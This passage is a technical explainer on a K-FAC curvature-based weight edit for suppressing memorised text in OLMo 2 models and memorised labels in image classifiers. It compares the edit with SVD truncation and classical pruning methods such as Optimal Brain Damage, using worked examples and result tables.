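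This error can be large for memorised content. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 examples, each private direction had a curvature of 500 on its own example and 0.05 on average. Suppose the 500 is the product of a squared activation of 100 and a squared gradient of 5, and no other example uses the same input or output direction. K-FAC averages the activation part to 100/10,000 = 0.01 and the gradient part to 5/10,000 = 0.0005. It then multiplies these averages to get 0.000005, which is 10,000 times smaller than the true average of 0.05.

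For a passage with twenty copies, the exact average would be 1, but the K-FAC value would be only 0.002. This error may help the curvature edit delete heavily duplicated text, but it would also make rare but general rules look flatter than they are. The error disappears if the memorised example shares its output direction with every other example. Merullo and colleagues do not compare K-FAC with exact Fisher matrices, so it is unclear how often the error occurs in a real model.

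Merullo and colleagues' version of K-FAC also treats each weight matrix separately. Martens and Grosse justified a similar simplification for the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which their training method needs. In their example network, ignoring the connections between layers gave a reasonable approximation of the inverse but a rather poor one of the Fisher matrix itself, which the curvature edit uses. Treating the matrices separately doesn't affect the ranking of components within one matrix, but it means the curvatures don't predict the combined effect of editing several matrices, such as a gate and an up projection whose outputs the layer multiplies together.

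A language model applies the same weight matrix at every position in a text, which complicates the calculation. The gradient for a text of 512 tokens is a sum of 512 terms of the form g aᵀ, and squaring that sum produces cross-terms between positions. Merullo and colleagues add up aaᵀ and ggᵀ one position at a time, which leaves the cross-terms out. The original K-FAC did not cover layers that reuse their weights, but the documentation of curvlinops, a software library for curvature calculations, lists a 2023 generalisation that does.

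### The Fisher matrix and sampled labels

K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix, which is itself a substitute for the Hessian. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) explains how the Fisher matrix and the Hessian differ by splitting the Hessian into two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and it equals the Fisher matrix for a model that predicts probabilities over a list of options, such as next tokens. The second comes from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights, multiplied by the prediction errors, and it is close to zero in a well-trained network.

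The match with the first part holds only if the gradients use labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the model gives the first a probability p of 0.9. Let z be the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens. The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p) = 0.09, whichever token comes next. The squared gradient is 0.01 if the label is the first token and 0.81 if it is the second. With labels drawn from the model's predictions, the average squared gradient is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which matches the second derivative. With the real next token as the label, it would be 0.01 or 0.81, depending on which token came next.

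Martens and Grosse warn against using the real labels, which gives a different matrix called the empirical Fisher. The error would be larger for memorised text than for most text, because the model is nearly sure of the real next token. When the model gives that token a probability of 0.999, the correct curvature is about 0.001, but the squared gradient for the real token is 0.000001. Real labels would therefore make a memorised passage look about a thousand times flatter than it is. Sampling labels also lets the method work on unlabelled data. Martens and Grosse found that a single backward pass with sampled labels was enough for a good estimate.

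### The curvature basis

The eigenvectors of a matrix as large as G ⊗ A would normally be out of reach, but they follow directly from those of the two small matrices. Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …. Each pair (i, j) gives a matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ of the same shape as W, and its curvature according to K-FAC is

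average of (uᵢ·g)² × average of (vⱼ·a)² = λᵢμⱼ.

For the gate projection, 11,008 output directions and 4,096 input directions combine into about 45 million components, as many as there are weights. Merullo and colleagues call this set the curvature basis.

Each component takes the part of the input along vⱼ and adds a proportional amount along uᵢ to the output. Its curvature is high if inputs often have a large part along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to changes in the output along uᵢ. If the loss hardly responds to those changes, the component can be flat even when inputs often have a large part along vⱼ.

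Goodfire compares the method to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The eigenvectors of A are the principal components of the inputs, computed without subtracting the mean. G adds how sensitive the loss is to each output direction. *AI Engram* (2026), a study of memory traces in neural networks, simplifies K-FAC by assuming that this sensitivity is the same for every direction. All the λᵢ are then equal, and only the inputs determine which components are flat.

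Any weight matrix is a weighted sum of these components:

W = sum over all pairs of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ.

The matrix C contains the same information as W in different coordinates, so no information is lost until some entries of C are set to zero.

### The curvature edit

For one weight matrix of a language model, the full procedure is as follows.

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model in sequences of 512. Merullo and colleagues use text from the mixtures on which OLMo was trained. At every position except the last in each sequence, record the input a to the weight matrix.
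2. Sample a next token from the model's predictions at each of these positions, compute the loss as if the sampled tokens were correct, and backpropagate it to get g.
3. Add up aaᵀ and ggᵀ over all recorded positions and divide by their number. This gives A and G.
4. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both. Put the eigenvectors of G in the columns of a matrix U_G and those of A in the columns of U_A, with the largest eigenvalues first.
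5. Compute C = U_Gᵀ W U_A.
6. Give each pair (i, j) the score λᵢμⱼ. The sum of all the scores is the total curvature mass, which equals the sum of the λᵢ times the sum of the μⱼ.
7. Choose a fraction ρ between 0 and 1. Starting with the highest score, keep pairs until their scores add up to at least ρ times the total.
8. Set all other entries of C to zero. Call the result C′, and replace W with U_G C′ U_Aᵀ.

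The matrix products in steps 5 and 8 handle all 45 million components together, so an implementation never has to build each one. The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the edited model runs at the same speed. For image classifiers, Merullo and colleagues collect the statistics from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using only the position from which the network reads its classification. For readers writing their own version, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) is a tutorial that presents the mathematics alongside runnable code.

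The user must choose which matrices to edit and what value of ρ to use. Merullo and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.6 to 0.9 on various sets of up to three layers. They chose ρ = 0.6 for the gate and up projections of layers 23, 24 and 25 in OLMo 2 7B. They used ρ = 0.75 for the up and down projections of the first and last layers (0 and 11) in the image classifier.

These choices weaken the claim that the method needs no examples of memorised text. Steps 1 to 8 use none, but Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 memorised passages for the 7-billion-parameter model and used half of them to tune the edit. Goodfire suggests that dataset statistics might eventually be enough to choose the settings.

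### A two-by-two example

In a small example, the matrix W has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 3), G has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and A has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). G and A both have the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The corresponding eigenvalues are λ = (9, 1) for G and μ = (8, 2) for A.

In these coordinates, W becomes the matrix C with rows (2, 1) and (1, 6). For instance, C₂₂ is half of 5 + 2 + 2 + 3, which is 6. The scores are

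- 9 × 8 = 72 for the pair (1, 1),
- 9 × 2 = 18 for the pair (1, 2),
- 1 × 8 = 8 for the pair (2, 1),
- 1 × 2 = 2 for the pair (2, 2).

They add up to 100. With ρ = 0.6, the edit keeps only the first component, which has 72% of the curvature mass. With ρ = 0.9, it keeps two, which have exactly 90%. With ρ = 0.95, it keeps three, which have 98%.

The ½λc² rule predicts how much each edit raises the average loss. Here the curvature λ is λᵢμⱼ and the distance c is Cᵢⱼ, so deleting a component should add ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² to that loss.

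| ρ | Components kept | Rows of the edited matrix | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (5, −2), (−2, 3) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 3 | (2, 1), (1, 0) | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2 | (1.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5) | 40 |
| 0.6 | 1 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 49 |

ρ is a share of curvature mass, not of components. In the table's example, the edit removes three of the four components when ρ = 0.6. The number it removes from a real matrix depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are.

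With ρ = 0.95, the edited matrix has lost a component but can still produce any output (it has full rank), because its two rows point in different directions. Truncating the singular value decomposition, another way to edit W, always lowers the rank. Merullo and colleagues report that their edited matrices keep full rank, and suggest this is one reason the edited model writes less garbled text than a truncated one.

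The 36 is the most surprising number in the table because the deleted component has only 2% of the curvature mass, yet deleting it is predicted to raise the loss almost as much as deleting three components. The predicted increase is this large because it grows with the square of the component's size, C₂₂, which is 6. The curvature edit does not use C₂₂, whereas an older pruning method includes it in its score.

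### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to make networks smaller without making them worse. The usual method was to delete the smallest weights, but a small weight can matter a great deal if the loss is very sensitive to it. They defined the saliency of a weight as the rise in training error from deleting it and estimated it as

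saliency of weight k = ½ hₖₖ wₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight and hₖₖ is the curvature of the loss along it. The recipe is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete some of the weights with the lowest values, and then retrain and repeat.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is close to quadratic, and that the effects of deleting several weights add up. The last assumption makes the method practical because it leaves only the diagonal of the Hessian to compute. Le Cun and colleagues called the full Hessian "enormous" even for their network of about 2,600 parameters, where it had 6.5 million entries.

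They tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits. The predicted rise in error matched the actual one for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that the two diverged, partly because interactions between weights began to matter and partly because the loss was no longer close to quadratic. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before even after 1,500 deletions.

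The curvature edit can delete far more than 30% of a matrix's components at once, and Merullo and colleagues do not retrain the model afterwards, so numbers like those in the table's last column are probably unreliable for real edits. They use curvature only to rank the components and then measure the effects directly, so they do not rely on such numbers.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the assumption that effects add up. In every problem they had studied, the Hessian had large entries off the diagonal. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full inverse of the Hessian, H⁻¹. When it deletes a weight, it also adjusts all the others to compensate, and the saliency becomes

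½ wₖ² / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ.

The tilted valley L = 25(x + y)² + 0.25(x − y)² shows how much this can matter. Suppose both trained weights equal 1. Deleting the first sets x = −1. If the second stays where it is, the loss rises by 25.25, exactly as Optimal Brain Damage predicts. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the second weight by 0.98, which moves the pair along the flat floor of the valley, and the loss rises by only 0.99.

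Hassibi and Stork tested both methods on a nine-weight network that computed "exclusive or" (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight that the network needed, even after retraining, while Optimal Brain Surgeon always deleted a harmless one. On three small benchmark problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of test accuracy.

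But as Wang and colleagues point out, Optimal Brain Surgeon has its own weakness when one deletes many weights at once. In the tilted valley, it gives each weight a saliency of 0.99, because either weight could compensate for the loss of the other. Deleting both, however, raises the loss by 100.

Wang and colleagues' solution is to change coordinates before pruning. In the curvature basis the components barely interact, at least within one layer and as far as K-FAC is accurate, so it is much safer to add up the increases in loss from deleting each one separately. Their method, EigenDamage, pruned in this basis six years before the curvature edit. It scores each entry of C by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², adds up the scores over whole rows and columns, and deletes the rows and columns with the lowest totals. This makes the network smaller, whereas the curvature edit deletes single entries and leaves the size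 unchanged.

The change of coordinates helped most when Wang and colleagues pruned heavily. They pruned two image classifiers at a ratio of 90%, retrained them on CIFAR-100 and compared EigenDamage with a version of Optimal Brain Damage that deletes whole channels (groups of weights that compute one output) in the original coordinates:

| Network | Accuracy before pruning | Optimal Brain Damage | EigenDamage |
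|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 73.3% | 58.1% | 65.2% |
| PreResNet-29 | 75.7% | 36.4% | 65.1% |

The comparison is not quite even for PreResNet-29, where EigenDamage removed about 92% of the weights and the other method removed almost 99%. For VGG19, both removed between 97% and 98%.

### Should the size of a component count?

In the curvature basis, the Optimal Brain Damage score is ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², while the curvature edit uses λᵢμⱼ alone. The two give the same ranking if all entries of C have the same size. In the two-by-two example they do not:

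| Pair | Size Cᵢⱼ | Curvature edit: λᵢμⱼ | Optimal Brain Damage: ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 72 | 144 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 2 | 36 |

The curvature edit deletes the pair (2, 2) first, whereas Optimal Brain Damage would delete it second to last, just before (1, 1).

Including each component's size is clearly better for keeping the average loss low. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), a method for compressing language models, chooses the new weights to minimise a K-FAC estimate of the damage. For deleted components, this estimate is the sum of λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², which is twice the Optimal Brain Damage score. By that standard, the curvature edit often deletes the wrong components.

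However, the curvature edit is meant to remove memorised content, which is a reason to leave the size out. To recite a passage, a model has to override the predictions it would otherwise make, and this may take a large effect on a few tokens. A large component along a flat direction would have that effect. Optimal Brain Damage gives such a component a high score and tends to keep it, so including the size could protect some of the memorised content. Components that do rare but useful work could also be large and lie along flat directions, and the curvature edit does not protect them.

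It would take an experiment to show which of these matters more, and Merullo and colleagues do not compare the two scores. The developer omrifahn proposes to compare them in a public reproduction project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, by running the edit once with λᵢμⱼ and once with λᵢμⱼ|Cᵢⱼ|². The project page lists only expected results, taken from Merullo and colleagues, so it is not a replication. The developer also names OLMo 2 1B as the target but tells users to load OLMo-1B-0724, from the earlier OLMo series. Results from that model would not be directly comparable with the published ones.

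### Pruning to lose something

The curvature edit deletes flat components to remove some of the network's behaviour, whereas classical pruning deletes low-saliency weights to preserve it. Both rely on the average loss changing little. This was the goal for Le Cun and colleagues, but Merullo and colleagues need it only to limit side effects. A low average loss after the edit does not show whether the model still reproduces its training data.

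The older work anticipated part of this aim. Hassibi and Stork hoped that pruning would remove the weights responsible for "learning the noise" in the training data. They gave this as a reason to drop the part of the Hessian that depends on prediction errors, since keeping it would penalise the network for failing to fit noise. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix removes the same part.

Other recent methods use flat directions for new learning. *CurvDelta* (2026) also computes curvature as λᵢμⱼ, but it leaves the existing weights in place and adds changes only in components that combine a flat input direction with a flat output direction. In the two-by-two example, that would be only the pair (2, 2). If κ is the highest curvature among the allowed components, a weight change of total size d within them raises the K-FAC estimate of the loss by at most ½κd² on the data to be preserved.

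This guarantee concerns an average, so it is compatible with the claim that flat directions contain memorised content. New learning within the limit could still overwrite a passage that appears in few of the preserved examples. If Merullo and colleagues are right about what flat directions store, methods like *CurvDelta* may erase some memorised text as a side effect.

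## How well the curvature edit suppresses memorised text and labels

If flat directions hold memorised content, memorised text should make more use of them than ordinary text does. Merullo and colleagues checked this in OLMo 2 7B before they deleted anything. They ran both kinds of text through the model and compared how strongly each activated a given component C of a weight matrix:

activation ratio = ‖C x_mem‖ / ‖C x_clean‖,

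where x_mem is the matrix's input for memorised text and x_clean its input for ordinary text. For this test they used only the input directions, the eigenvectors of A, and grouped them into bands from highest to lowest curvature.

At the input to MLP layer 22, activation along the bottom half of the directions was 23.1% higher for memorised text, while activation along the top tenth was 26% higher for ordinary text. The differences for the bands in between fell in order between these two. The singular vectors of the weights showed no such order. They separated the two kinds of text in the last layer and in the gate projection around layer 20, but in the last layer memorised text activated the largest singular directions more than ordinary text did.

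Part of the difference may be unrelated to memorisation. A is computed from a sample of training text, so its top eigenvectors are the directions in which typical text has the most activation. Unusual text should therefore have relatively more of its activation in other directions, even if the model has not memorised it. Many of the memorised passages are unusual. The published samples include a run of evenly spaced numbers, a list of Spanish verb tenses and part of an HTML tutorial. A comparison with equally unusual text that the model has not memorised would help test this explanation, but Merullo and colleagues do not report one.

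The image classifiers largely avoid this problem because their wrong labels were random, so the mislabelled photographs look like any others. In the last layer, activation along the top tenth of directions was still more than twice as high for ordinary photographs as for memorised ones. The network must be processing the memorised photographs differently because it memorised them.

### Recitation before and after the edit

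To find memorised passages, Merullo and colleagues took 112-token windows from the pretraining corpus Dolma. They kept a window if the model's most probable token matched the text at every position in the window's 48-token suffix, and they removed near-duplicates. They used half of the resulting 1,000 passages to tune the curvature edit and to train BalancedSubnet (BSN), which learns from such passages which weights to delete, and kept the other half for testing.

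A second test used 512 memorised historical quotes that had been left out of tuning and training. The model had to produce only the last eight tokens of each quote.

The curvature edit, labelled K-FAC in the table, kept 60% of the curvature mass in the gate and up projections of layers 23 to 25. The SVD edit deleted the smallest half of the singular components in the gate projection of layer 21, and the smallest 0.5% in the up and down projections. The loose score, "near-exact", allows differences of up to a quarter of the suffix.

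| Model and edit | Pretraining text, exact | Pretraining text, near-exact | Quotes, exact | Quotes, near-exact | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BSN | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.19 |
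| 1B, BSN | 3.0% | 5.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 7.2% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 6.3% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.94 |

All three edits nearly eliminate exact recitation of the pretraining passages, but BSN does much worse than the other two on the quotes. Some of the gap between the two tests comes from suffix length, because a 48-token suffix gives the model six times as many chances to make an error as an eight-token one. Average edit distance divided by suffix length is a fairer comparison. For K-FAC at 7B, it is 0.70 on the pretraining passages and 0.63 on the quotes, so the edit disrupts both about equally. For BSN, it falls from 0.86 to 0.18. BSN has learned to suppress text like its forget set, but not most of the quotes.

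This is the strongest result in favour of methods that do not train on a list of memorised passages. However, Bernstein and colleagues distinguish this kind of edit from unlearning, which aims to remove chosen examples. Someone who has to erase one person's phone number cannot target it with the curvature edit, which may or may not remove it along with other memorised text.

The pretraining passages may not have been held out, so the quotes are safer evidence. The paper's appendix says the passages were held out, but Goodfire's explainer describes the same test as using sequences that both methods had trained on. The 1B figures don't resolve this, because the K-FAC figure probably comes from a different set. The appendix lists 125 passages in the 1B test set, and 2.8% of 125 is 3.5 passages.

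### What the edited models write

In the samples that Merullo and colleagues publish, BSN often makes the 7B model repeat the word "measure" on memorised passages. This can also happen on harmless prompts. Asked for the opposite of up, the model answers "down" and then starts repeating "measure". After the K-FAC edit, the model usually writes fluent text that departs from the original. Given the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, the edited 7B model places Privet Drive in London.

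The unedited model completes a verse from Matthew's Gospel in the King James wording, in which the wedding "was furnished with guests". After the K-FAC edit, it writes that "the wedding hall was filled with guests", which is the New International Version's wording. The strict score counts this as a success because the text no longer matches exactly, but the model may have swapped one memorised translation for another.

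All six edited models still reproduce the preamble to the US Constitution word for word, at least as far as "domestic Tranquility". We would expect this from the dilution argument, since averaging dilutes heavily duplicated passages the least. Duplication may also help explain why K-FAC leaves more of the quotes than of the pretraining passages, though nobody has counted how often each quote appears in the training data.

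### Targeted deletion or general damage?

The K-FAC edit raises the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, to 22.84. The unedited 1B model scores 23.19 on the same text, so by this measure the edit removes about nine-tenths of the 7B model's advantage over the 1B model.

A model with that much damage might recite less even if the damage had nothing to do with memorisation. If an edit changed the model's top choice at a random 7% of positions, the chance of getting 48 tokens in a row right would be 0.93⁴⁸, or about 3%, close to the 3.4% that Merullo and colleagues report. Because a single wrong token breaks an exact recitation, a low score on long passages is weak evidence of what the edit removed.

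The quotes are more informative. At the same 7% error rate, about 56% of them (0.93⁸) would survive. The K-FAC edit left only 16.1%. This is a rough guide because real errors are not spread evenly, but it suggests that the edit suppresses memorised quotes more than light random damage would.

A better check would be to delete randomly chosen components until perplexity reached 22.84 and count how many passages the model still recites. Merullo and colleagues do not report such a control. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) includes one for a different method, which removes attention heads from GPT-2-XL and the Pythia models, which are older open language models. When the pruning targeted heads that were redundant for predicting Wikipedia text, recitation fell and perplexity on that text stayed the same or improved. Removing heads at random instead raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity to 146.82. The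 choice of heads therefore greatly affects perplexity, but this result cannot replace the missing control because attention heads are not MLP components.

Perplexity also doesn't distinguish between kinds of damage. Merullo and colleagues compared each edited model's ten most probable next tokens with the original's, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. BSN had the highest perplexity of the three edits at 7B, but its rankings stayed closest to the original's, scoring 0.97 against 0.91 for both K-FAC and SVD. BSN's damage is probably concentrated in fewer places, while the other two edits make smaller changes in many. At 1B, BSN had the lowest perplexity of the three, so the paper's general claim that the curvature edit maintains lower perplexity than BSN holds only for the 7B model.

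### Does curvature matter?

The SVD edit does about as well as K-FAC at 7B, even though it orders the components without using text, gradients or curvature. On the 500 pretraining passages, K-FAC's 3.4% and SVD's 3.0% differ by two passages. On the quotes, K-FAC leads by about seven out of 512, which could easily be chance, and SVD has slightly lower perplexity. K-FAC has a clearer lead in reducing near-exact recitation of quotes, to 23.8% against 30.4% for SVD.

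Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular-vector and curvature bases may partly coincide. If training makes a weight matrix most sensitive to the directions its inputs use most, the largest singular components will resemble the high-curvature ones, and deleting the smallest will remove much the same content as the curvature edit. They did not test this alignment directly. Alternatively, many ways of removing components from the later MLP layers may reduce recitation, and the choice of basis may matter less.

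The 7B comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the two edits also differ in which matrices they change. K-FAC changes six matrices in three layers, while SVD makes nearly all its changes in one matrix of another layer. Isolating the effect of curvature would require deleting components from the same matrices in both bases, with the same rise in perplexity.

K-FAC's advantage over SVD is clearer at 1B. It leaves 27.7% of the quotes, compared with 39.6% for SVD, and its perplexity is slightly lower. With around 650 quotes, a gap of 12 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. But K-FAC suppresses quotes less well at 1B than at 7B, and two model sizes are too few to show whether its advantage over SVD depends on scale.

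Text is also slightly more fluent after the K-FAC edit than after SVD. Merullo and colleagues saw dropped function words or incoherent text in two of their SVD samples and in none of their K-FAC samples.

### Mislabelled photographs

The vision experiment is a cleaner test because each memorised image has a true label that the edited network can predict instead. Merullo and colleagues applied the K-FAC edit to the first and last layers of the classifier trained with 10% random labels. They applied the SVD edit to the same layers, keeping 5% of the singular components.

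| Edit | Mislabelled images given their wrong label | Mislabelled images given their true label | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the K-FAC edit, the network names the right object in 66.5% of the mislabelled photographs, close to its 71.7% accuracy on the validation images. If it had never seen the wrong labels, the two figures should be about equal, so those labels seem to have little influence left. General damage could also cause the network to forget wrong labels, but it would not make the network name the right object this often or improve accuracy on photographs outside the training set, as the edit did.

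The edit's curvature statistics come from 10,000 images, less than 1% of ImageNet's training set. Most of the mislabelled photographs were not used to compute them, so the edit could not have targeted each one individually.

The vision experiments also give the fairest comparison with SVD, since both edits apply to the same layers and remove the same share of wrong labels. K-FAC recovers 7.6 points more of the true labels than SVD, and its validation accuracy is 3.9 points higher. This is the best evidence that the curvature basis itself matters.

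The size of the improvement in accuracy is less certain, because the paper gives the unedited network's validation accuracy as 67.0% in one place and 68.7% in another. The gain is 4.7 points from the first baseline and 3.0 from the second. The classifier trained without label noise reached 77.2%, so the edit recovers between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels, depending on the baseline.

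Bernstein and colleagues recovered true labels less successfully in their ResNet-20 experiments. They used a different architecture, image size and method of computing the Fisher matrix, any of which could explain the gap. Their results, which come from outside Goodfire, still support the basic finding that flat directions in a classifier can hold memorised labels.

### Weight decay

How well curvature separates memorised from ordinary images depends on the weight decay used in training. Merullo and colleagues trained versions of the classifier with weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6 and kept everything else the same. The activation ratios of the different curvature bands generally moved further apart as weight decay increased, with a large jump at around 0.3, the value in the standard training recipe they used for their main experiments. The singular vectors separated less sharply.

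A plausible reason is that weight decay pulls every weight towards zero unless the loss holds it in place, and few examples affect the loss along a flat direction. What remains there after strong weight decay is therefore more likely to be needed to fit a memorised example, while weak weight decay may also leave remnants of the random starting weights. Merullo and colleagues do not test this explanation. They report activation ratios for these networks but not the results of editing them, so it is unclear how much worse the edit would work on a network trained with little weight decay.

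### Tuning and replication

The curvature edit was tuned using known memorised passages, but it depends on such examples much less than BSN does. BSN uses its examples to decide which individual weights to remove, while the curvature edit uses them only to choose a few settings, which cannot encode particular passages. This probably helps explain why the edit also affects the quotes.

Someone editing a new model needs memorised passages from it to choose the settings, or has to guess them. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and warns that it can be heavy-handed and still miss some memorised examples. The method also needs text to compute the curvature statistics. For OLMo 2, that text came from the model's public training mixtures. Most leading models do not have public training data, and Merullo and colleagues do not test whether other text would work as well.

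All of the language results come from two models in the OLMo 2 family. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of the edit on any language model. The closest is an unfinished reproduction project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*. According to its instructions, the paper does not say which layers Merullo and colleagues edited in the 1B model. The 7B settings can't be reused directly because they apply to layers 23 to 25, and the 1B model has only 16 layers. The project plans to try layers 11 to 13, which are at about the same relative depth.

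## Other ways to factorise weights

The SVD edit suppressed recitation in OLMo 2 7B about as well as the curvature edit, although it used only the weights. Curvature is therefore only one way to choose which parts of a matrix to delete. Other methods find the parts from the weights alone or from the activations that a chosen text produces, or learn them through training.

### Singular value decomposition

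SVD writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The pᵢ are perpendicular output directions and the qᵢ are perpendicular input directions, all of length 1. The singular values σᵢ set the strength of each part. Truncation keeps the first k parts and deletes the rest. No other matrix of rank k is closer to W, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The gate projection of OLMo 2 7B has at most 4,096 such parts, compared with 45 million components in its curvature basis.

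A matrix can be close to W and still behave very differently. The two-by-two matrix from the curvature example, with rows (5, −2) and (−2, 3), has singular values of 6.24 and 1.76. The part with the larger singular value lies along (0.85, −0.53), only 13 degrees from (1, −1), the flattest direction in that example. Truncating the matrix to this part therefore keeps most of what the curvature edit deletes first. The truncation preserves 93% of the total squared weight, but K-FAC predicts that it will raise the loss by about 103. The curvature edit with ρ = 0.6 preserves less than 10% of the squared weight, and the predicted rise is only 49.

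The two bases agree when the singular vectors of W are also eigenvectors of G and A, and training can push a matrix towards this. Suppose someone trains with plain gradient descent and a weight decay penalty of ½γ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. When training settles, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel, so

W = −(1/γ) × average of g aᵀ.

Suppose also that the tokens fall into groups that share no directions. Each group contains a fraction f of all tokens, which have activations of size α along an input direction v and gradients of size β along an output direction u. SVD then finds each uvᵀ, up to its sign, as a part with singular value fαβ/γ. Its K-FAC curvature is fα² × fβ², or (fαβ)². Curvature rises with the singular value, so both methods rank these parts in the same order. Rare groups come last, and truncation deletes them without running any text through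 the model.

Real training differs from this in several ways. Different kinds of text share directions. Gradients of opposite sign cancel in the average of g aᵀ but both add to the curvature, so a direction can have high curvature but little weight. The formula also uses gradients for the real next tokens, whereas K-FAC uses gradients for tokens sampled from the model's predictions.

Researchers were already using truncation before the curvature edit. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that deleting small singular parts of selected matrices in a language model, especially in late MLP layers, could make the model better at answering factual questions. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, found that singular values and vectors develop differently in networks fitted to random labels than in networks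 that generalise. Both results fit the idea that memorisation affects the singular values, but neither shows which singular parts store which examples.

There is also evidence that a weight's size can be a poor guide to what it does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, although for some features, such as one for Chinese text, the largest connections were also the useful ones. Ranking connections by a Fisher estimate of their effect on the predictions worked better than ranking them by size, and deleting the 70% ranked lowest raised the loss by only 0.01. These results are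 for single connections, not singular parts.

### Factorising by activation covariance

Unlike SVD and the curvature basis, the method in *AI Engram* lets the user specify which content to remove. It starts from a target, such as a set of passages or all photographs of cats, and a reference set of everything the model should keep.

Let the columns of X⁺ be the inputs to W on the target examples, and let the columns of X⁻ be its inputs on the reference examples. The aim is to find a part W⁺ of the matrix that gives the same output as W on the target and no output on the reference. This means minimising

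‖(W − W⁺)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖².

Write Σ⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ. These are the covariance matrices of the two sets of inputs, without subtracting the mean or dividing by the number of examples. Setting the derivative with respect to W⁺ to zero gives W⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻) = WΣ⁺, and therefore

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†.

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse but ignores directions in which no input has a component. The edited matrix is W − αW⁺, where α sets the strength of the edit.

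If an input direction is an eigenvector of both covariance matrices, with eigenvalues s⁺ and s⁻, the edit with α = 1 removes a fraction s⁺/(s⁺ + s⁻) of the weight matrix's response to that direction. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 examples, suppose the target is one memorised example with a private input direction that no other example uses, and all examples use the shared direction equally. The edit then removes the whole response to the private direction but only 1/10,000 of the response to the shared one.

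*AI Engram* presents the formula as the solution under a strict condition, W⁺X⁻ = 0. This cannot be right in general, because if the reference inputs span the input space, only the zero matrix meets the condition. The formula does solve the softer problem above exactly, and the paper describes the result as a soft filter.

The same formula follows from K-FAC if the loss is equally sensitive to every output direction, so that G = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. With N examples in total, A = (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)/N. To suppress the response to the target, one can take a gradient step on ½‖WX⁺‖², whose gradient is WΣ⁺. A natural gradient step multiplies this by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so it moves further along flat directions. Under K-FAC it becomes

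G⁻¹(WΣ⁺)A† = (N/σ²) WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†,

which is W⁺ times a constant. Subtracting W⁺ is therefore one natural gradient step of a particular length. Leaving out G also saves the backward pass.

In image classifiers, deleting the part for one class brought accuracy on that class close to zero and barely affected the others. On CIFAR-100, the other classes in the same broader category lost an average of 0.80 percentage points of accuracy. Recognising a class like "maple tree" relies mostly on general knowledge, so these tests provide little evidence about memorised examples.

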